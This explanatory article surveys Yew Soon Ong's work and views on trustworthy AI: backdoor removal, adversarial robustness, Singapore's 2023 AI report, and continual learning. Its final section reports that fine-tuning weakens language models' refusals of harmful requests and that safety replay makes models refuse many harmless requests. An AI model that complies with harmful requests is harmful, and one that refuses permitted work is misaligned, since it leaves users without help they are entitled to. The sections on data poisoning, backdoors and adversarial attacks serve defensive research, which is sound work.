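# Yew Soon Ong's public views on trustworthy, robust and safe AI

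## Ong's career and his early research on attacks against neural networks

Yew Soon Ong is a Singaporean computer scientist who works on optimisation and machine learning. He is Distinguished AI Fellow at the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), Singapore's national research agency, and Endowed Yidan Professor in Artificial Intelligence at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). He became A\*STAR's Chief AI Scientist on 1 May 2019, according to an older A\*STAR staff profile, *Professor Ong Yew Soon*, and held the post until 2026.

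Ong has spent most of his career on evolutionary computation, a family of search methods in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and builds the next generation from the better ones. His speciality, memetic computation, adds a round of local improvement to each candidate. He studied electrical and electronic engineering at NTU, took a doctorate in computational engineering design at Southampton, and chaired NTU's School of Computer Science and Engineering from 2016 to 2018. His older official profile does not mention safety, but the current one, A*STAR's *Prof Ong Yew Soon*, ends its list of his research fields with "safe and resilient AI systems" and includes trustworthy AI in his present focus.

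Readers can easily confuse Yew Soon Ong with Luke Ong, also a professor at NTU, who helped lead the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety. Luke Ong is founding dean of the college in which Yew Soon Ong holds his chair. Luke Ong is also Chief Scientist of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, according to SICW's *Speaker*, a biography for Singapore International Cyber Week. The "Prof Ong" whom NTU (2025) quoted on interpretable and accountable AI, after a keynote in Budapest on safe reinforcement learning, was Luke Ong.

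### What counts as Ong's own opinion

Ong's papers are the firmest evidence of his views, since he put his name to their claims. They are joint work, though, and a defence that works on small images is little evidence of what he thinks of AI risk in general. Abstracts of his talks may be closer to his own words, but they are short, and organisers may edit them. One, in Singapore Management University's event programme *AI at the Crossroads*, is for a lecture on how language models change the way people learn and do research. Interviews would be better still, but English-language web and news searches turn up none in which he discusses trust or safety. Chinese-language media may have carried some.

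The FRC Study Team, led by Ong, wrote *New Foundations of AI*, a 2023 report for Singapore's National Research Foundation. Ong presumably accepted its contents, but readers can't attribute any particular sentence to him. The unsigned web pages of A\*STAR's Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) are weaker evidence of his views. In a news item, *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025*, A\*STAR calls Ong an advisor to the centre and "instrumental in establishing" it, which connects him to its aims but doesn't show that he wrote its pages.

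### How a classifier learns, and how it fails

The papers on attacks that Ong co-authored in 2019 concern image classifiers. An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and gives a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship or truck. To train one, developers run labelled pictures through a neural network and compute a loss for each, usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$. This loss is near zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows as $p_y$ falls. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) moved slightly, and adjusts every weight a little to lower the loss. After many rounds, the developers measure accuracy on test pictures that weren't used in training. On CIFAR-10,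 a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, an ordinary network classifies about 95% of the test pictures correctly.

That figure indicates later performance only if the pictures the classifier is given in use resemble the test pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may fail at night. A*STAR's *Research Focus*, one of CFAR's unsigned pages, describes both deliberate attacks and changes in the environment as causes of such shifts.

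An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Attackers find such inputs with the same calculus that trains the network. They hold the weights fixed and compute the input gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each *pixel* moved slightly. Then they move the pixels so as to raise the loss:

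$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the alteration. The condition under the maximum means no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step towards higher loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the limit after each one. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps.

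Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts part of the training data. The aim is either to damage the model generally or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. A backdoored model behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

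In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) tried to find and remove backdoors without knowing which classes the attacker had chosen or how many images were poisoned, and without a set of images known to be clean. Alvin Chan, then at NTU, is first author of this paper and the two described below.

The attack they studied takes pictures of one class, say ships, adds a trigger and relabels them as another class, say frogs. A network trained on the result calls a ship a frog only when the trigger is present. Chan and Ong reasoned that such a network must contain neurons that respond to the trigger alone, with weights large enough to outvote the neurons that recognise a ship. If so, the input gradients of poisoned pictures should be unusually large at the pixels where the trigger sits. They modelled each picture's input gradient as

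$$z = \theta\mu + g$$

where $\mu$ is the trace of the trigger, $\theta$ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, and $g$ is random noise. Under this model $\mu$ is the leading eigenvector of the average of $zz^{\top}$, roughly the direction in which the gradients are strongest, and standard linear algebra recovers it.

The program then measures how strongly each picture's gradient points along $\mu$ and uses this to sort the pictures of each class into two clusters. The clusters are similar in a clean class but far apart in the attacker's target class, which identifies that class and its poisoned pictures. A further gradient comparison identifies the class that the poisoned pictures came from. The defender then corrects their labels, adds the recovered trigger to pictures of the other classes so that the trigger no longer predicts any one class, and retrains the network for one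 pass through the data.

Chan and Ong ran 18 experiments on CIFAR-10, using nine pairs of classes and two kinds of trigger: a faint image laid over the whole picture, and a single coloured pixel. In each experiment they poisoned a tenth of one class, about 1% of the training set. The defence raised the share of test pictures classified correctly from 1.2–16.6% to 87.8–97.6% for those with the overlay, and from 0.4–3.0% to 81.4–98.2% for those with the pixel. Accuracy on the full clean test set fell by at most one percentage point. An earlier method, which must be given the target class and the share of poisoned pictures, did about equally well at suppressing the pixel trigger.

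These effects are large, but the attackers in the main experiments took no account of the defence. An attacker who knew that the defender would look for one strong direction in the gradients might use several triggers, or design one to leave a weaker trace. Omitting such attackers turned out to matter a great deal in the other branch of this research.

### Training a network to have picture-like gradients

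The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout training and teaching it the right answers on the altered pictures. It works but is slow, because every attack step needs another pass through the network. Researchers had also noticed that, as a side effect, the input gradients of an adversarially trained network look like faint versions of the pictures, while those of an ordinary network look like random noise.

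Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, asked whether the relation also runs the other way, so that a network trained to have picture-like gradients would become robust. Ong is the third of four authors. Their method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In JARN the "produced image" is the classifier's own input gradient, and training minimises

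$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(A(J))\big)\big]$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $J$ is the input gradient for picture $x$ (the Jacobian of the title), and $A$ is a small adaptor layer that brings the gradient's values into the range of a normal picture. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is a real training picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The discriminator is trained to increase $L_{\text{adv}}$ by correctly distinguishing pictures from gradients. The classifier and the adaptor are trained to reduce it by producing gradients that the discriminator classifies as pictures. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{adv}}$ relative to $L_{\text{cls}}$, and it was 1 for CIFAR-10. Chan and colleagues also added random noise to the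 training pictures, and they used the extra term only in the last quarter of training to save time.

They tested JARN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. On the digits, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 0% to 98.1%. On house numbers, under PGD-20, it rose from about 2% to 26.8%. CIFAR-10 was the hardest test:

| Training method (CIFAR-10, accuracy in %) | Clean | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
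|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise only | 94.0 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
| Adversarial training (7-step PGD) | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| JARN plus one-step adversarial training | 84.8 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |

The combination in the last row performed slightly better than full adversarial training and took 294 seconds per pass through the data instead of 704.

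In the row for JARN alone, accuracy fell by nearly half each time the attacker doubled the number of steps, with no sign of levelling off, whereas adversarial training lost little between ten steps and twenty. Noise alone also accounts for much of the gain, and for nearly all of it against the five-step attack. The theory gave limited support too. It rests on an earlier theorem in which the resemblance between gradient and picture sets a rough upper limit on robustness. Raising that limit does not by itself make a model more robust, and Chan and colleagues relied on the experiments to show that robustness improved.

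A companion paper, *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019), replaced the real pictures with a teacher, a network that is already robust. A student network trains on clean pictures and is rewarded for input gradients that a discriminator cannot tell from the teacher's. A further term penalises the squared difference between the two gradients. The teacher can have a different design from the student and come from a different task. With a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, the best CIFAR-10 student kept 45.1% accuracy under PGD-20 and 43.0% under a 100-step attack, close to the 45.3% of adversarial training at 100 steps. The student's accuracy levels off as the number of steps grows, which makes these results more believable than JARN's. With a teacher trained on handwritten digits, the student's accuracy fell from 56.9% after ten steps to 43.5%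 under PGD-20, and the paper gives no result for it beyond 20 steps.

### What stronger attacks found

Within months, Croce and Hein (2020) independently tested JARN in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They argued that researchers were overrating their own defences because they tested them with badly tuned PGD. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

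AutoAttack cut JARN's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the reported 15.5% to 0.26%. Croce and Hein had retrained the network from the published code, and its accuracy on clean pictures (93.79%) closely matched the original, so a faulty copy probably doesn't explain the drop. Self-adjusting PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the part of AutoAttack most similar to the original paper's attack, alone cut accuracy to 2.06%, while Square Attack left it at 71.43%. Chan and colleagues had checked whether JARN merely hid useful gradients from the attacker and concluded that it did not. They seem to have been right, since the gradients led to adversarial examples for almost every picture. The original attack had stopped too soon. Croce and Hein's tables do not include JARN combined with adversarial training, so its reported 46.7% remains unconfirmed.

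JARN was one of many defences with overstated results. Of the 49 non-randomised models that Croce and Hein tested, all but one did worse than their authors had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. These findings helped change how researchers test defences. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark, now uses AutoAttack and invites outsiders to design attacks against particular models. In April 2026 it ranked JARN 97th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10, two places above an undefended network. The leader, which scored 73.71%, was a very large adversarially trained network that had also learned from 300 million synthetic pictures. JARN was meant to avoid this computationally demanding approach. The list does not include the teacher-and-student method.

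Researchers have nonetheless continued to study input gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) returns to the simpler idea of penalising the gradient's size without constraining its appearance. Chan and colleagues had tried a version of this as a baseline and measured 0% accuracy under PGD-20. The 2024 paper used AutoAttack from the start. Running the extended version on the paper's main model took more than five times as much computation and raised the attack's success rate by only 0.08%.

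## The 2023 national report: what trustworthy, safe and explainable AI mean

Singapore's National Research Foundation (NRF) commissioned *New Foundations of AI* to help decide which kinds of AI research the country should invest in. Ong led the work from August 2021 to January 2023, with seven other researchers from local universities and A\*STAR. More than 30 people contributed, including lawyers, psychologists and sociologists. The team held workshops with AI experts, companies, heads of government agencies and members of the public. It revised the text after comments from NRF's advisers and four outside reviewers, including Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are the study team's and may not be NRF's. The founder of an advertising firm edited the text, which is another reason not to treat its wording as Ong's.

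Some of the report's wording goes back to Ong, though. *AIR5* (Ong and Gupta, 2018) sets out five goals for AI research: rationalizability, resilience, reproducibility, realism and responsibility. Abhishek Gupta, then Ong's colleague at NTU, also contributed to the 2023 report. The two texts define resilience in almost the same words, and both use the examples of a doctored stop sign and of pneumonia patients with asthma. Where they agree, Ong has published the same view under his own name.

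The study team organised its advice around four "foundations", which it chose to balance the risks of AI against its growth:

- Responsible AI covers people's responsibility for how they use AI, and the design of systems around human values.
- Sustainable AI means making progress with less data, computing power and other limited resources.
- Rationalizable AI behaves in ways that people can explain as if a person had acted.
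- Synergistic AI combines specialised AI components with one another and with people.

In the short term, the team advised Singapore to consider "investing big" in computing so that its researchers could work on the largest models, even though what such models do is hard to explain. It treated cheaper models that are also safe, resilient and rationalizable as a long-term investment.

### Five qualities of responsible AI

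The team divided responsible AI into five qualities, and conceded that they overlap.

| Quality | The study team's definition |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Available, reliable and secure, under transparent and accountable governance |
| Safe | Preserves privacy, data security and user confidentiality |
| Resilient | Keeps high predictive accuracy under adversarial attack |
| Ethical | Avoids bias by race, gender or any other factor, even if the data or the algorithm introduces it |
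| Humane | Aligned with human values; enhances people's abilities, empowers individuals and society, and respects their autonomy |

By this definition, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian would still count as "safe" as long as it leaked no data. The team departed from the definition in a later chapter, where it named adversarial attacks and data poisoning as two of the most pressing threats to the *safety* of deep learning models, although its list puts resistance to attack under resilience. For that claim it cited a 2021 work on "safe deep learning" by Alvin Chan, Ong's co-author on the attack papers, so this second meaning probably came from Ong's circle. Elsewhere the team used "unsafe" in the everyday sense, to describe cancer treatments that IBM's Watson system had wrongly recommended.

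The same chapter lists JARN and the teacher-and-student method among the available defences but does not mention that AutoAttack had reduced JARN's accuracy to almost zero in 2020. The team did rate adversarial training as the most effective defence, which agrees with the independent tests.

The team mentioned alignment with human values only in a phrase under "humane", and did not discuss whose values these should be or how anyone would check that a system follows them. "Goal alignment" also appears in a list of research topics on teamwork between people and AI, where it concerns representing and tracking a shared task. The team mentioned loss of control in passing, listing "AI redesigning itself uncontrollably" as a risk alongside misuse by malicious people. On the same page, they described AI surpassing human intelligence within a few decades as an exciting possibility. They proposed no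 work on controlling such a system in any of the report's ten research chapters.

Ong and Gupta had been just as brief in 2018. They noted that people often discuss "dystopian scenarios of robots taking over the world", then turned to machine ethics. They asked how far AI may look into private data, how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injury against the certainty of property damage, and how autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. They argued that developers could not settle such questions alone and would need lawyers, political scientists and ethicists.

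### The literature count

To show that Singapore should do more, the study team counted articles on responsible AI published since 2018. Responsible AI was the main topic of only 9 of the 103 articles with a Singapore affiliation (9%), compared with 70 of the 150 it found worldwide (47%). The team then described these percentages as the shares of all AI articles that were related to responsible AI.

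These percentages are 70 out of 150 (46.7%) and 9 out of 103 (8.7%). They describe articles that the team had already selected for their connection with responsible AI, so they do not measure its share of AI research as a whole. The stated reading is far off, since the team's own publication table lists 50,816 AI publications from the United States alone for 2018 to 2021, and 47% of those would be almost 24,000.

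Even with the right description, the comparison is weak. The team named no database or search terms for this count. If the two searches were alike, Singapore produced 103 of the world's 150 articles, which is hard to believe. It would also have produced 9 of the 70 articles mainly about responsible AI, or 13%, an unusually large share for a country with less than 2% of the AI publications from the 15 countries in the table. The team warned that publication counts give an incomplete picture, but still concluded from them that the subject needed more attention in Singapore.

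### Explanation, cause and uncertainty

A deep network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and nobody can tell why it gave an answer by reading its millions of weights. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave an output.

Developers can make AI explainable by building an interpretable model, one simple enough to understand directly. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so anyone can see what each input contributed. Developers can also train an opaque model and explain its answers afterwards. They might fit a simpler model that imitates its outputs, or draw a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. The study team counted both approaches as rationalizable AI.

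The team also wanted models to learn causes as well as correlations. Countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many Nobel Prizes, but the team attributed both to national wealth, so eating more chocolate would not win a country more prizes. A model that has learned only the correlation may predict well until someone acts on its advice. The team hoped that causal models could also answer "what if" questions, so that a bank's system could tell a rejected applicant which change would get the loan approved.

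The last part of rationalizability is uncertainty. Ong and Gupta pointed out that an explanation doesn't show how confident a model is, and that a rational model should be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. One method they cited runs the same input through a network many times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. If the answers vary widely, the user is warned that the model is uncertain. The study team also observed that deep networks handle uncertainty badly under distribution shift, which is when a warning would be most useful.

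### The asthma rule

Both texts illustrate the need for explanation with a medical project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also tried a program that learns readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia.

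This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The program had data on the patients' condition but not on this extra care, so asthma looked protective. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

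The neural networks had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew how to correct this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried about similar errors they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, leading the networks to rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had made the same error about asthma, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

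Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible readable model, which they call a GA²M:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it into a risk score, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how much one feature $x_j$, such as age, adds to the score. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features, and the program keeps only the most useful pairs. Since the contributions add up, a doctor can check each one separately and delete or redraw any that make no medical sense.

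They trained and tested the model on records of 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because those patients got earlier or more intensive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the 1990s network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning program happened to produce no rules about them.

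The study team presented the asthma rule as an example of how a *lack* of rationalizability can endanger lives. This is slightly inaccurate, because the program that learned the rule was the readable one, which is how the error could be seen. Ong and Gupta had explained this correctly in 2018. Readability was not enough by itself, because someone still had to recognise that the rule was medically wrong and find out why the data supported it.

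### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

The study team asserted a "fundamental trade-off" between explainability and accuracy, arguing that transparent models are easier to understand but opaque deep networks perform best. It offered no measurements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already called the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, especially for data made up of meaningful features such as a person's age or number of past offences.

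One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three readable rules, using only age and past crimes, was about as accurate. She had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Switching between algorithms changed performance by at most 1% in that work, but being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data and led to significant improvements.

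The results of Caruana and colleagues support her. They compared readable and opaque models on the pneumonia records, and on a larger set for predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
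| GA²M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but the networks of the 1990s scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia records, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M. So on the study team's own leading example, a good readable model loses little or no accuracy. Logistic regression, which is also readable, did lose accuracy, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on which readable model the developers try.

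Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of this kind. She argued that researchers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define for images. In the 2021 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, she and her co-authors found no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, though they accepted that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. Calling the trade-off "fundamental" is therefore too strong for medical records or court data. The study team was closer to the truth about large language models, because no model that people can read in full does the same work.

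### Do explanations reflect how a model reached its answer?

People have to rely on explanations produced afterwards for those opaque models, and Rudin objected to these as well. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. It may also give the wrong reason for a correct prediction. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanatory model could imitate its outputs quite well with the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though the original never uses race. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" is almost identical to the map for "transverse flute".

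Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness has become a more pressing concern with language models, since they can write fluent explanations of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted how other models would behave, with and without seeing those models' explanations. For every model tested, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

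So these explanations do carry information. Even in the best cases, though, about two thirds of the errors remained, and Rudin's arrest example shows that a statement can help people predict a model's output without describing its reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful". Asking a model to explain itself may change its answer, and the model may offer a misleading rationale to please the user. The paper also rejects existing faithfulness tests for self-explanations, because they assume that models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, whereas a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on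 different assumptions and their results vary by task and model.

The study team had noticed part of this difficulty. It complained that researchers had no agreed vocabulary or objective measures for judging explanations, and that most methods served engineers rather than ordinary users. Yet it also said that in safety-critical uses, such as medical diagnosis and driving, it was imperative to "fully understand and verify" what a system has learned before deployment. No current explanation of a large neural network meets that standard. Taken literally, the standard would rule out such networks for those uses, and the team did not say whether it intended this.

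### Recommendations on safety

The study team called for a "pre-emptive approach". The team said that because AI has so many uses, developers should examine every stage of training and deployment for points where a malicious actor could get in. It expected a long arms race between attackers and defenders, and wanted Singapore to invest in more advanced defences. This is sensible security advice and fits the attacks that Ong's group had studied, but it assumes that the danger comes from an outside attacker, which was not the case with the asthma rule.

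The team also suggested making AI more trustworthy through federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model together. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to a central server, which combines them. The data stay private, which makes the system safer in the first sense the team gave the word. But the method can also make the system less safe in the second sense, because the server can't inspect what each participant trained on. The team's chapter on federated learning lists data poisoning and backdoors among the unsolved problems.

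On human control, the team wrote that a "60-40% human-AI partnership seems the most plausible", since people would keep the larger share. The figure comes from De Cremer and McGuire's 2022 paper, *Human-algorithm collaboration works best if humans lead (because it is fair!)*. David De Cremer also contributed to the 2023 report. He and McGuire ran two experiments, with 237 and 684 participants, on how people prefer to share decisions with algorithms at work. Participants considered it unfair for the algorithm to lead and would give up substantial sums of money to avoid it, but they did not want to exclude it entirely. The 60–40 split describes their preference, and the experiments did not test whether it leads to fewer accidents or better decisions. The figure also does not specify which decisions a doctor or driver should keep.

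In ETHOS's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), two Singapore government officials, Bernice Khoo and Marvin Lee, described the report as a key reference for national research priorities. They listed these priorities as responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI. The list no longer includes "rationalizable" AI. Khoo and Lee put the opacity of AI models and malicious attacks under responsible AI, and used "reasoning AI" mainly for collaboration between people and machines.

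## A*STAR's research programme: robustness to changed data and recovery from failure

A\*STAR officially opened the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR) on 7 December 2022 with three research themes: artificial general intelligence, "Resilient & Safe AI" and sustainable AI. Ong took part in the ceremony as Chief AI Scientist, alongside the centre's director, Ivor Tsang (A\*STAR, 2022). CFAR had already been running for some months. *International Collaboration for Education and Research in AI* (A\*STAR, 2022), which announces an agreement with the Japanese research institute RIKEN that July, lists the same three themes. In a call for grant applications that summer, A\*STAR (2022) described Tsang as leading the centre and Ong as advising it.

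A\*STAR did not say who chose the themes. Ong probably had some influence, since in 2018 he had made resilience one of his five goals for AI research, and he was leading the national study that made sustainable AI one of its foundations. A\*STAR has since replaced "Resilient & Safe AI" with a theme called "Ethical and Trustworthy AI".

### Withstanding a shift, or recovering from it

CFAR explains the theme on an unsigned A\*STAR page, *Resilient & Safe AI*, so the reasons given are the centre's position and only indirectly Ong's. Training fits a model closely to one dataset, so the model may fail when an attack or a change of surroundings causes a distribution shift. Such errors can be catastrophic in a self-driving car or an automated diagnosis. CFAR therefore wants models that withstand these shifts, which it calls "safe", and that recover when a shift does make them fail, which it calls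 "resilient". The 2023 report used "resilient" for something close to CFAR's "safe", and defined "safe" as protecting privacy, data security and confidentiality.

Explanations of how a model makes decisions can help engineers fix its faults and build in fail-safes. A\*STAR gives no example of a fail-safe, but a car might slow down and alert the driver when its camera images look unlike anything in the training data.

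The claim that shifts in data cause failures is well supported, including by the attacks on Ong's own defences. Recovery is harder to count as safety, because someone must first notice that the model is failing, collect examples of the new conditions and retrain it. That delay hardly matters for film recommendations, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has done its harm before retraining starts. Recovery protects people who encounter the car later. Until the model is retrained, safety depends on the fail-safe, and A\*STAR does not discuss how recovery and the fail-safe should work together.

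### An example: driving by day and by night

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a car maker's image classifier is right on 95% of pictures taken by day and 60% of those taken at night. At first, 90% of the pictures come from daytime driving, so overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$$

The company then starts selling to taxi firms, whose cars drive as much at night as during the day. Overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, although the model hasn't changed and handles each kind of picture as well as before. If the engineers repeat their test on the original pictures, they will still get 91.5%.

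A model that was "safe" in CFAR's sense would have done nearly as well at night from the start. To make this one recover, the engineers have to train it further, and the result depends on which pictures they use:

| Invented example (accuracy in %) | Day | Night | Overall, 90% day | Overall, 50% day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Retrained on night pictures only | 70 | 90 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
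| Retrained on night pictures and old day pictures | 94 | 90 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Retraining on night pictures alone raises overall accuracy for the taxis by 2.5 points but lowers daytime accuracy. Private owners, who drive mostly by day, would be much worse off than with the original model.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for day and night pictures. If the new training examples are all night pictures, a fall in daytime accuracy doesn't increase the training loss, so training can overwrite what the network learned about daylight.

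Continual learning is the attempt to add new tasks or data without this loss. Ong's study team sorted the remedies into three groups in its 2023 report for the National Research Foundation, Singapore.

Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data, as in the last row of the table. It is simple, but the developer has to keep the old data. If the data are medical records or pictures of people in the street, keeping them may conflict with privacy.

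Regularisation needs no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the earlier task. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). In the form used by Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, and with the labels changed to fit the car, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{night}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{day}}\right)^2$$

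Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights and $\theta_i^{\text{day}}$ is its value after the daytime training. $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the daytime loss is to that weight, so changing an important weight adds a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If it is too high, the network learns little from the night-time training, and if it is too low, the network loses what it learned from the daytime training.

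The last family, parameter isolation, gives each task its own weights. The engineers could freeze the daytime weights and train an extra set for the night. Daytime accuracy then can't fall, but the model grows with every task, and at dusk the car must select which set to use.

The study team valued continual learning mainly because it saves data and computation. It discussed continual learning alongside other ways of reusing what a model has learned, and described them all as important for sustainable AI. It also warned that researchers had paid too little attention to two side effects, the leaking of private training data and the transfer of bias from one task to another. CFAR lists continual learning under safety, as a way for models to adapt to shifts and recover from them. These aims can conflict in practice, because a developer who wants to save computation will prefer small updates,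 but making sure that each update is safe means repeating all the old tests.

### How further training can undo safety training

The study team described forgetting as the loss of previously learned tasks, but a model can also forget its safety training. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Their customers often fine-tune the models, which means training them further on tasks of their own. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken the refusals. It also points out that continual-learning research has focused much more on preserving skill at earlier tasks than on preserving alignment, meaning that a system pursues what its developers and users intend.

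Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect over several updates. They trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. After every task they gave the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether it had complied.

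Averaged over the six orders, Mistral's rate of harmful compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. Every sequence left the model less safe than at the start. The models also got much better at their new tasks, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have missed the loss of safety.

The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Llama's harmful compliance was 10.4% after the science questions when it learned them first, but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. A developer therefore can't certify a training set as permanently harmless, because its effect depends on what the model has already learned. For the same reason, a safety test is valid only for the version of the model that was tested.

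Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tried replay, mixing 500 safety examples into the data for each task: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. They trained the model on these examples either to give the supplied answers (ordinary replay) or to match the original model's numerical scores for each possible next word (distillation). The table gives averages over three of the six orders. The "refused" columns show how often the models refused harmless requests in a test set of especially suspicious-looking ones.

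| Training (figures in %) | Mistral: harmful, complied | Mistral: harmless, refused | Llama: harmful, complied | Llama: harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
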